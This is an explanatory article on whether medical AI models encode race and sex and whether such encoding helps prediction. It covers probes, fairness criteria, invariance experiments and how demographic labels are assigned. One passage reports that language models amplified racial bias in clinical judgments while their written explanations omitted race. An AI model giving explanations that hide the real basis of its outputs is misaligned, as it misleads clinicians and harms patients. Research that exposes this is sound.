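# Can it help a model to encode demographics? Learned, task-specific groupings and human-defined categories such as race and gender

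## What it means for a model to encode demographics

A machine-learning model encodes demographics when the numbers it computes about a person, between input and prediction, allow someone to work out that person's race, sex or age more accurately than by guessing. Models often do this without being trained to identify demographic groups. For example, a model that detects fluid around the lungs may also encode a good deal of information about the patient's sex. Many researchers regard this as a defect to remove, because the information could lead the model to treat people differently. Others reply that accurate prediction often requires the information, and that a grouping a model learns for one task may fit people better than the categories on a hospital form. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where the dispute took its present form in 2022 and 2023.

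Radiologists had tacitly assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on chest X-rays labeled with each patient's self-reported race, then tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.91 to 0.99. The AUROC for "Black", for example, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who reported being Black gets a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

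It is still unclear what the networks respond to. Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious candidates, but body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with 0.61 at best, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build with 0.65. They also could not find the signal in any one place. A ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole, and the networks could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not recognise them as X-rays. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy and colleagues (2022) got a different result from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their models predicted age and sex well, even across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. Duffy and colleagues attributed the models' limited success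 with race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large hospital populations. The two results need not conflict, since a chest X-ray may contain information that a heart ultrasound does not, and Gichoya and colleagues concede that many small differences together might explain part of what they found.

The signal, whatever it is, correlates with a social category. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and their labels are patients' self-reported race. They worried that diagnostic models might use the same signal without any doctor being able to notice, but they did not consider the ability to predict race to be the issue in itself.

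### Representations and probes

Researchers have to examine a diagnostic model's internal workings to find out whether it carries such a signal. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new set of numbers. An X-ray enters the first layer as a grid of brightness values. People usually call the output of the second-to-last layer the model's representation of that X-ray. In a common design, DenseNet-121, this representation consists of 1,024 numbers. The final layer multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of disease. Training adjusts the 1,024 numbers, along with the weights, until the probabilities are accurate. None of the numbers has a predefined meaning, so nobody can tell by looking at them whether they contain information about race.

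A probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to recover some property from the representation. They freeze the diagnostic model so that it can't change, run a set of X-rays through it, and record the representation of each. They then train the probe to predict, say, sex from these representations, and test it on patients who were not in its training data. The probe's score, usually an AUROC, measures how decodable sex is from the representation.

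Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe can recover a good deal even from a network with random weights, so its score means little without that baseline for comparison. A powerful probe may also memorise its training examples instead of reading the representation. This is one reason many researchers prefer a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that decodability depends on the dataset as well as the model, so the choice of patients also matters.

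Gichoya and colleagues had already tried a test of this kind on a disease model. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones and colleagues repeated it with the controls it needed. They trained a DenseNet-121 to detect 14 conditions in X-rays from CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford, without giving it the patients' race or sex. A probe on the frozen model then recovered race with an AUROC of 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients. The AUROC for sex was above 0.90. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found demographic information in disease models for skin and eye images as well.

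Newer foundation models, which learn from large collections of data and serve many tasks, also encode demographics. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, examined CheXzero, a model that had learned from X-rays and their radiology reports, without disease labels. They picked 480 X-rays from MIMIC, a public collection from a Boston hospital, with equal numbers from each sex, age band and racial group. A linear probe identified female patients with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged the same images. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race.

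The comparison slightly favors the model. The probe was trained for the task, while the radiologists, by design, were not. CheXzero was also trained on MIMIC, the dataset the test images came from. But these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference on race.

### Recoverable, represented, used

Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero missed disease more often in some groups, including Black women, than in others, and that these gaps were wider than the radiologists'. They suggested that the encoding might explain the gaps. It might, but a probe cannot establish this, because it tests only whether the information can be recovered from the representation. "The model encodes race" can mean that race is recoverable in this way, that the model has a distinct component that tracks race as such, or that the model uses race, so that its predictions would change if the information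 were different. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, define encoding in the weakest of these senses, as recovery at better than chance. They add in a footnote that the word may mislead, since a representation that captures only disease will still correlate with group membership wherever the disease does.

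Group membership can be recoverable from a model's representation even if the model has no feature for group. Suppose the representation is a single number, 1 if the heart is enlarged and 0 if it is not, and that 30% of group A and 10% of group B have enlarged hearts. Guessing "group A" whenever the number is 1 does better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60.

Glocker and colleagues probed both their disease model and a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The ImageNet network had never processed a medical image, so it cannot have learned a feature for race in X-rays or learned to use one in diagnosis. Yet the probe recovered race from it almost exactly as well as from the disease model, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79. An untrained network with random weights still gave 0.67 to 0.75. Much of what the probe recovered was therefore information in the X-rays that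 almost any transformation of them would preserve.

A model can carry information that has no effect on its output. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with points on a sheet of paper, each either blue or orange and either a cross or a circle. Colour depends on the sum of a point's two coordinates, and shape depends on the difference between them. A model that predicts colour needs both coordinates, so its representation contains everything required to recover shape. But its final layer adds the coordinates together, which discards the difference. A probe for shape would succeed perfectly even though shape has no effect on the model's output. A successful probe is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that their own disease model used race, though they could not exclude weaker effects.

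Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised it. To test whether a brain or network uses information, researchers usually remove or change that information and see whether the output changes.

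Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested six models on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC. For each of 24 patient attributes, they worked out which part of the representation a linear formula could predict from the attribute, and subtracted it. They then trained a new classifier on what remained and measured how far its AUROC fell, averaged over ten X-ray findings. Probes recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but subtracting it lowered the classifier's AUROC by less than 0.001. For race (Black or White), the probe AUROC was 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. Probes recovered heart failure less accurately, with an AUROC of 0.774, but subtracting it caused a much larger drop of 0.018. How easily a probe finds an attribute is evidently a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on it.

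The subtraction removes only the linear part of the signal, and a more flexible probe could still recover sex and race afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. The team also trained a new classifier each time, so a small drop in performance means that a linear classifier can manage without the attribute, but the original classifier may still have used it. Age mattered more than sex or race in this experiment, and *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) found that erasing demographic information from chest X-ray representations narrowed the differences between age groups in how often a model called sick patients healthy.

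Sometimes all three claims hold. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied two of Google's Gemma 2 language models with a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a large set of features, many of which a person can interpret. They ran hospital discharge summaries through the models and looked for the feature that best predicted whether the patient was Black. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, yet this feature identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It was active on the words "African American" and also on mentions of cocaine and prison.

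Ahsan and Wallace then artificially raised the feature while the models judged, from 500 summaries, whether a patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising the corresponding feature for white patients changed little, and none of the models' written explanations gave race as a reason. These models therefore have a distinct feature that can drive their output. It is less clear how much the feature affects output when it is not artificially raised, since switching it off reduced bias in a simple story-writing task but did not reliably do so in realistic clinical tasks.

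### Three criteria of fairness

Even proof that a model uses race would not settle whether the model is fair. Most fairness assessments compare a model's outputs across groups rather than examining its representations, and the criteria they use can conflict. Demographic parity requires equal rates of positive predictions in every group. Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (the share of sick people whom the model flags) and equal false positive rates (the share of healthy people whom it flags). Calibration by group requires predicted risks to match observed rates within each group, so that the outcome occurs in about 20% of the people given a 20% risk.

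Suppose a disease affects 40 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, and a model flags people as follows.

| | Group A | Group B | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 | |
| Healthy people flagged | 6 of 60 | 8 of 80 | |
| Share of the group flagged | 38% | 24% | Demographic parity fails |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | Equalized odds holds |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | Equalized odds holds |
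| Share of flagged people who are sick | 84% | 67% | Calibration by group fails |

The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, but it flags group A more often, which violates demographic parity. If it assigns a 77% risk to everyone it flags, which is correct for the two groups combined, it is not calibrated within each group, because the figure is too low for flagged people in group A and too high for those in group B.

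Making groups more equal on one criterion tends to make them less equal on another. To bring group B up to 38 flags, the model would need to add 14, but only four sick people in that group are still unflagged. At least ten of the new flags would go to healthy people, raising the group's false positive rate from 10% to more than 22%. The conflict arises because the groups differ in prevalence, the share of people who have the disease. Parikh and colleagues note that when prevalence differs and prediction is imperfect, no model can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration by group. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the purpose at hand.

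### The two questions at issue

If recovering demographic information from a model shows neither that the model uses it nor that the model is unfair, erasing it could still be a sensible precaution, provided the model stayed as accurate. A model that carries the information could use it as a shortcut, a correlation that holds in the training data but fails at another hospital. Petersen and colleagues doubt that the information can always be erased without reducing accuracy. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so an accurate detector must flag women more often, which makes its output alone evidence of a patient's sex. The first dispute is over whether accurate prediction needs demographic encoding, and for which tasks. Both mathematical proofs and experiments address this question.

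The second question is whether an encoding that a model learns is better than the human-defined category it would replace, and by what measure. Hospitals record race and gender in categories that institutions or patients chose without a particular diagnosis in mind. Petersen and colleagues suggest that a model might instead learn a task-specific encoding, often a continuous one, of only the aspects of ethnicity or sex that bear on the prediction. They suggest this could serve people whom the usual categories fit badly, such as nonbinary patients or those of mixed race, but they call this view highly idealized.

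## Whether accurate prediction requires demographic encoding

Petersen and colleagues' argument about breast cancer applies to any disease that is more common in one group than another. Suppose a disease affects 300 of the 1,000 people in group A and 100 of the 1,000 in group B, and a model flags exactly those 400 people. Group A then accounts for 300 of the 400 people flagged, and group B for 900 of the 1,600 not flagged. Someone who saw only the model's output and guessed "group A" for everyone flagged and "group B" for everyone else would be right about 1,200 of the 2,000 people, or 60%.

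Several diagnoses together give more information about a patient's group than one does. With ten independent diseases, each affecting 30% of group A and 10% of group B, someone could guess a patient's group with 79% accuracy from the correct diagnoses alone. In a simulation, Petersen and colleagues drew each disease's prevalence in each group at random, and the guesses kept improving as they added diseases. They expect the same problem with models that trace the outlines of organs, since the size and shape of organs vary with age and sex.

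A model whose output revealed nothing about a patient's demographic group would therefore have to get some diagnoses wrong. The same four researchers and two others later restated the argument and tested it with new experiments (Parikh et al., 2026).

### Marginal invariance forces errors

The strictest way to keep a model from encoding group membership is marginal invariance, which requires representations to have the same distribution in every group. If 5% of group A's X-rays produce a certain representation, 5% of group B's must too. This leads to demographic parity, meaning that positive predictions are equally common in every group. The final layer computes a score from the representation alone, using the same formula for everyone, and a single threshold turns the scores into yes-or-no predictions. X-rays with the same representation therefore get the same prediction, whichever group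 they come from.

Parity in turn forces errors whenever prevalence differs. Within a group, the number of people flagged can differ from the number of sick people only through mistakes: every false alarm adds one to the number flagged, and every missed case takes one away. The difference between the two numbers is therefore never larger than the number of mistakes. Let π_A and π_B be the prevalence in each group, e_A and e_B the error rates, and q the share of people flagged, which parity makes the same in both groups. Then

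e_A ≥ |q − π_A| and e_B ≥ |q − π_B|.

The distance from π_A to π_B cannot exceed the distance from π_A to q plus the distance from q to π_B, so

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this bound for every possible algorithm. In the example the prevalences are 30% and 10%, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20%. If the model flags 200 people in each group, it misses at least 100 sick people in group A and flags at least 100 healthy people in group B. If it flags 300 in each, it can avoid errors in group A but flags at least 200 healthy people in group B. If it flags 100 in each, it can avoid errors in group B but misses at least 200 sick people in group A. The minimum total is 200 errors in all three cases, and only their distribution between the groups changes.

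Zhao and Gordon also point out that the bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. Suppose group B had only 100 members, ten of them sick. A model that flagged 30% of each group could make as few as 20 errors among 1,100 people, an overall error rate below 2%. But all 20 errors would be in group B, a 20% error rate for that group.

The same arithmetic shows why parity conflicts with equalized odds. The share of a group that a model flags is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the prevalence in that group and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When both rates are the same in two groups with different prevalence, the shares flagged can match only if TPR equals FPR. Such a model would be useless because it would flag sick people no more often than healthy ones.

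Marginal invariance can also require the unequal treatment it seems to rule out. If a disease has a different mix of presentations in each group, a model can produce matching distributions only by giving similar patients from different groups different representations. To do that, its earlier layers have to respond to signs of group membership in the image. Petersen and colleagues conclude that the unequal treatment has only moved from the final prediction to the step that computes the representation.

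Parity is sometimes a reasonable goal. Petersen and colleagues mention the allocation of scarce resources, and they accept that some differences in prevalence are artefacts of how hospitals collected the data. Researchers can then balance the training set so that prevalence is equal. But this invariance may not last, because a group's overall distribution depends on its proportions of sick and healthy members. When Parikh and colleagues trained marginally invariant models on balanced data and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence, the difference in positive prediction rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

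In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) give a more general proof that removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. They call removal effective if an ordinary model would have encoded the information, and harmless if nothing useful for the prediction is lost. They assume that ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict the label. Any group information the model would have encoded was therefore useful in the training data, and it is also useful in test data from the same distribution. This holds whether the groups differ in how common the disease is, in how it appears, or in how doctors label it.

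Two features of this proof limit what it can justify. If doctors mislabel one group's X-rays, group information helps a model reproduce their mistakes, so a drop in accuracy measured against those labels may not mean the predictions are worse. The assumption about ordinary training is also an idealisation. Glocker and colleagues could recover race from networks that had never been trained on X-rays, so real networks evidently carry group information that training did not select for its usefulness. Removing that information might not reduce accuracy.

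### Matching only people with the same diagnosis

Class-conditional invariance is a weaker requirement. Representations must have the same distribution for sick people in both groups, and likewise for healthy people, but the proportion of sick people may differ between groups. The model therefore flags the same share of sick people in each group, and the same share of healthy people. This means the groups have equal true and false positive rates, which is called equalized odds.

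The flawless model in the example can satisfy this condition. It flags all the sick and none of the healthy, so it flags the groups at different overall rates. Someone could use its output to guess group membership, so class-conditional invariance permits demographic encoding. Class-conditional invariance also holds when prevalence changes, provided that sick and healthy people in each group look the same as before. In the test where marginal invariance failed, the equalized-odds gap of the class-conditional models stayed small, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

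However, class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds, so it generally conflicts with calibration by group when prevalence differs. This conflict applies to scores, but not necessarily to yes-or-no decisions. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) examines how calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. In the earlier table of 100 people per group, for instance, the model could assign the people it flags a risk of 84% in group A and 67% in group B, and everyone else a risk of 13% in group A and 5% in group B. These scores are calibrated within each group, and a threshold of 50% still flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both. But each score now identifies the person's group exactly. So when the evidence about a patient is inconclusive, calibration by group can require scores to contain far more demographic information than a perfect diagnosis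 would.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, question whether a model should be calibrated to each group's own prevalence, since the same evidence then leads to different predicted risks in different groups. They propose calibrating every group to one common prevalence instead, so that the same evidence leads to the same risk. They tested this on chest drains, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model that learns to associate drains with the condition becomes overconfident when a drain is present and underconfident when it is absent, and calibrating to a common prevalence largely corrected this. The case for doing the same with demographic groups is weaker, because if a disease really is three times as common in one group, the adjusted figure is no longer a patient's actual chance of having it. Kina and Petersen suggest only that their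 alternative may be preferable, and leave its implications for fairness to later work.

Class-conditional invariance can also distort differences that a label omits. The label "sick", for example, may cover both mild and severe disease. Suppose 200 of the 300 sick people in group A have a severe form, but only 20 of the 100 in group B do. The model must give the same share of sick people in each group the representation for severe disease. If that share is 40%, it must represent at least 80 severely ill people in group A as mild cases and at least 20 mildly ill people in group B as severe ones. The same representation then means something different in each group, which would mislead a doctor who used the scores to decide whom to treat first.

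Petersen and colleagues make a similar point about images that are harder to read. Breast or fat tissue can obscure part of an X-ray, which should make a model less confident. If such tissue is more common in one group, matching the representations across groups would hide a justified difference in confidence. Someone who wants only equal error rates can avoid these problems by adjusting the decisions instead of matching the representations.

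### Changing a patient's sex in an X-ray

None of this addresses the worry behind much of the research, that two patients with similar bodies might get different predictions because of their race or sex. Petersen and colleagues argue that this worry is about how a model treats individuals, and that group statistics are a poor way to express it. A more direct requirement is counterfactual invariance, which means that the prediction should not change if only the patient's sex were different.

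The difficulty is deciding what counts as "everything else", because sex affects the shape of the torso, the distribution of tissue, the size of the organs and the way some diseases appear. If researchers change all of these, they turn a woman's X-ray into a typical man's. Petersen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model whose output stays the same under so complete a change satisfies equalized odds at the level of scores, which brings back the conflict with calibration. If researchers change only some of them, they have to decide which, and whether a model passes the test may depend on their choice.

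These decisions vary considerably in recent work on generating such images. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) uses a causal diagram in which sex, race, age and disease influence how a chest X-ray looks. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) adds lung size as a separate cause, which makes it possible to study the effect of changing sex while holding lung size fixed. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), which tests for reliance on race, assumes that anatomy is independent of race and holds anatomy fixed. That assumption excludes any anatomical difference that accompanies race in the data.

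Even with a clear definition, producing the image remains a problem. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that a standard technique for changing the disease in a generated X-ray also changed the patient's apparent race and sex. *Leveraging Vision-Language Foundation Models to Reveal Hidden Image-Attribute Relationships in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that a leading method based on an explicit causal model altered the patient's anatomy. Nobody can check the results against a real image, because no patient has a second X-ray showing them as the other sex. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026), which uses photographs of faces, states that a true counterfactual for sex is impossible to obtain in practice.

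*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) draws on philosophy and social science to argue that social categories such as race and gender may not allow counterfactual manipulation. If a person's race consists partly of their history and how others have treated them, it is unclear what it would mean to change their race and leave the rest of their life as it was. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) takes a more modest view, treating a change of sex or age as a question about what the image would look like. Counterfactual tests are still useful in this narrower sense, because if editing a particular visual feature changes a prediction, the model relies on that feature. But passing such a test cannot establish that a model's predictions do not depend on race or sex as such.

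### Experiments with removal

Parikh and colleagues tested the two kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two X-ray tasks. The tabular tasks were to predict high income (the Adult dataset), a high-level occupation (a Dutch census), a high rate of violent crime in a community, credit card default in Taiwan, and reoffending within two years (COMPAS, from US criminal justice). The X-ray tasks were to detect edema (excess fluid in the lungs) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in CheXpert images. The researchers removed group information with fair normalizing flows, which transform the data reversibly so that its distribution is nearly the same in each group.

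The researchers created part of the difference in prevalence by deleting data. In the Dutch census, 33% of women and 63% of men have a high-level occupation. The researchers deleted half of the women who had one, which lowered the women's figure to 20%. For the X-ray tasks, they deleted half of the women's images that showed the disease. The table gives the results, averaged over three training runs. Each arrow goes from the ordinary model's result to the marginally invariant model's result. The calibration gap is the difference between the groups in how far the average predicted risk is from the actual rate.

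| Task and groups | Prevalence | AUROC of group probe | AUROC of prediction | Equalized-odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (women / men) | 6% / 31% | 0.93 → 0.58 | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.40 | 0.02 → 0.23 |
| Dutch census (women / men) | 20% / 62% | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.71 | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.22 → 0.44 |
| Crime (smaller / larger Black population) | 15% / 69% | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.85 → 0.67 | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.23 → 0.55 |
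| Taiwan credit (women / men) | 12% / 25% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.68 | 0.08 → 0.14 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| COMPAS (White / Black) | 24% / 54% | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.71 → 0.64 | 0.15 → 0.11 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Edema (women / men) | 20.5% / 30.9% | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.83 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| Cardiomegaly (women / men) | 8.5% / 16.0% | 0.98 → 0.64 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 0.01 → 0.07 |

The Dutch results match the theory most closely. Marginal invariance reduced the difference in positive prediction rates from 0.30 to 0.01, but the AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.71 and the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The deletion of women's records does not explain this, because the invariant model still had an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27 with the census's natural prevalences. But its error rates for women and men added up to 0.70, while the difference in prevalence would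 have allowed a total as low as about 0.3. Unequal prevalence makes some loss unavoidable, but most of these errors must have other causes, such as useful information that the method discarded along with sex.

On the other four tabular datasets, the AUROC fell by between 0.07 and 0.18, and the equalized-odds gap widened on all but COMPAS, where it narrowed. The change in the gap depends heavily on the threshold for a positive prediction. The researchers had chosen the threshold that best separated positive from negative cases in a validation set. With the conventional threshold of 0.5, marginal invariance narrowed the gap on every tabular dataset except the Dutch one. On Adult, it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Parikh and colleagues explain that on several of these datasets the weakened models rarely gave anyone a score above 0.5, and a model that flags almost nobody makes similar errors in every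 group. The narrower gaps are therefore hardly an improvement, but they do show that the widening does not hold at every threshold.

On the X-ray tasks, by contrast, marginal invariance lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 on both tasks and roughly halved the equalized-odds gap. One likely reason is that the ordinary models had exaggerated the difference between the sexes. For edema, the shares of women and men flagged differed by 15 percentage points, although prevalence differed by only 10. Bringing the shares closer together therefore brought the error rates closer too, up to a point. The equalized-odds gap for edema was 0.02 at a medium setting and rose again to 0.05 when the researchers pushed the model further towards parity. The smaller difference in prevalence also means that parity forces fewer errors. For edema, parity requires a combined error rate of at least about 0.10, which an imperfect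 model would probably exceed anyway.

Marginal invariance worsened the edema model's calibration. The ordinary model's predicted risks were about right for both sexes, but the marginally invariant model overestimated women's risk by 7 percentage points on average and underestimated men's by 3. This is expected in theory, since a model that gives both sexes the same distribution of scores cannot reflect the difference in prevalence between them.

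Class-conditional invariance did somewhat better on the X-rays. The AUROC was again within 0.01 of the ordinary model's, the equalized-odds gap fell to 0.02 for edema and 0.01 for cardiomegaly, and the calibration gaps were 0.07 and 0.05. The tabular results are weaker evidence for the method because the averages that Parikh and colleagues report do not match their figures for the individual training runs. The averages show a smaller equalized-odds gap on four of the five datasets, including a drop from 0.28 to 0.08 on Adult, but the three Adult runs have gaps of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.48, all worse than the ordinary model's.

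Removal was incomplete in every experiment. On the tabular data, the best probes still recovered group membership from the marginally invariant representations with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.58, and on the X-rays they recovered sex with AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64. The X-ray results therefore show that a model can lose much of its information about sex with little loss of predictive performance, but not how large the loss would be if all of that information were removed. A smaller exploratory study, with one training run for each of 51 configurations, suggests that the loss would be larger. The edema models with almost no recoverable information about sex in their representations had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary model.

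Some popular methods removed very little demographic information. In adversarial training, a second network tries to recover sex from the representation while the main model is trained to prevent this. After this training, a new probe could still recover sex from the edema model with an AUROC of 0.95, even though the equalized-odds gap was only 0.03. A small gap is therefore not evidence that the information was removed. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier reports of benefits from demographic removal may reflect side effects of failed removal.

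Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina. They used adversarial training too, so their models may also have kept much of the group information. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, removal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, for both groups and for all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. Accuracy fell most where group membership was hardest to recover from the images. They suggest that in those cases the signs of group and the signs of disease are more tightly entangled. This could help explain why removal lowered accuracy so much on the Dutch data, where the probe had started at 0.77, and so little on the X-rays, where it had started at 0.98.

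### How much encoding accuracy requires

The argument implies a minimum level of encoding. Someone who knows only whether each person has the outcome can recover group membership with an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the difference in prevalence between the groups. For the Dutch data this minimum is 0.71, close to the 0.77 that the probe achieved on the ordinary model. For edema it is only 0.55, compared with 0.98 for the ordinary model's representation. Unequal prevalence accounts for most of the encoding in the Dutch model but very little of it in the X-ray model. Parikh and colleagues accept that their ordinary models encoded more than they needed. They recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that still allows accurate, robust and fair prediction, partly because a model may use the excess as a shortcut.

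When outcomes differ between groups, any accurate model therefore contains some recoverable group information. This doesn't mean the model needs a feature for race or sex, as the enlarged-heart example showed. The case for a group feature is stronger when the evidence is inconclusive, as in the calibrated-scores example, where a patient's correct risk depended on how common the disease was in their group. Even then, the model could use whatever causes the difference between groups. If a lung disease is more common among men because more of them smoke, signs of smoking may provide all the information that sex would.

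The experiments with altered prevalence cannot show how often this happens. Parikh and colleagues deleted half of the positive cases among women, which created a difference that had no cause in the women's bodies or circumstances, so a model could account for it only by detecting sex. This may be why the three ordinary models with the smallest calibration gaps, those for Adult, edema and cardiomegaly, were also the ones from which the probe recovered group most accurately.

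## What race and gender categories record, and what they add to prediction

Outside experiments with deleted records, differences between groups have causes. A race or gender label can help a model by acting as a proxy for causes that its other inputs miss. How well it does this depends on what the label records, which is often unclear.

### Who decides a person's race

A race label records how someone classified a person at a particular time, under rules that keep changing. In the 1890 US census, census takers had to sort people of African descent into black, mulatto, quadroon and octoroon, according to their supposed share of African ancestry. By 1930 they had to record anyone with any known African ancestry as Negro. Mexican was a race in the 1930 census, but in 1940 it was not, and most Mexican Americans were counted as white. Someone of Indian descent could have been recorded as Hindu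 in 1930, white in 1970 and Asian in 1980. Census takers usually decided a person's race until 1960, when many households began filling in their own forms. Nobody could choose more than one race until 2000. In 2024 the federal government adopted standards that add a Middle Eastern or North African category for people it had previously classified as white.

Outside the census, it can be hard to find out who chose a person's race label. The COMPAS records of criminal defendants, a standard dataset in fairness research, come from a sheriff's office in Florida. For *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the journalists who had made the data famous how the county determined a defendant's race, and he did not know. Police records may rely on what the person says, an older record or an officer's impression, and the same person's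 recorded race can change from one record to the next. In medicine, too, the source of the label varies. At the clinic in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, patients stated their race or a technician inferred it. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician describes having to guess or ask a patient's race when a heart-risk calculator required an answer to "Black, White, or other?"

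Even people who use the same list of races apply it differently. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, studied four collections of photographs that sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian. They trained a classifier on each collection to learn how it assigned race, then compared the four classifiers' labels for the same faces. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the classifiers' agreement averaged 0.78 on faces labeled Black and 0.62 on faces labeled White. The classifiers also agreed far more about Korean faces (0.96) than Filipino faces (0.47), and more about Gambian faces (0.89) than Ethiopian faces (0.58).

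Each ethnic sample had only 27 to 49 faces, but a shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the overall disagreement. When Khan and Fu split one collection into thirds and trained a classifier on each third, those three classifiers usually agreed more than the four original ones did, even though each was trained on fewer examples. The rules for assigning the same category names seem to differ between collections.

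*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers from the field's main conference between 2018 and 2020. The papers used different notions of race, sometimes within a single analysis. Few described how they had chosen their categories, and even fewer justified the choice. The categories often resembled those in US anti-discrimination law, but the habits and values of computer science influenced them just as much.

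### What "socially constructed" implies

Social scientists generally describe race as socially constructed, meaning that historical events and institutions created the categories and could have produced different ones. The categories still have real effects. If lenders and landlords turn people away because of their perceived race, those people may end up poorer and living beside busier roads, which may harm their lungs. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that racial categories are ranked statuses, so a dataset that treats them as neutral personal descriptions leaves out the ranking.

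Hanna and colleagues argue that fairness research should treat race as a relation between people and institutions that has several dimensions, rather than as a fixed attribute of a person. How a person identifies, how others perceive them and what is recorded on their file may all differ, and which of these matters depends on the question. A study of police stops would need to know how officers perceive drivers, while a study of inherited disease would need ancestry, for which all three are imperfect substitutes. According to *Research supports moving away from race as a risk factor* (2025), an analysis of more than 230,000 genomes from a US government research program found gradients of genetic variation within self-identified racial groups.

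A category that people invented can still help with prediction. Postal codes, for example, predict income quite well. Some critics of race-based medicine argue that a social category has no place in a medical formula, but *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) replies that they have not explained why being social should exclude it. Because race is socially constructed, though, its correlation with health may hold in one country or decade and not in another. A formula fitted to Black Americans may not suit Ghanaians in Amsterdam, even if both groups would choose the same racial category on a form.

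### Sex, gender and the body

Medical records often contain a single M or F, which may refer to sex or to gender. Sex usually means a set of bodily traits, including chromosomes, hormones and reproductive organs, that mostly but not always occur together. Gender means how people identify and the social roles that others expect of them. Some researchers specify which they used. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) used patients' assigned sex, not their reported gender.

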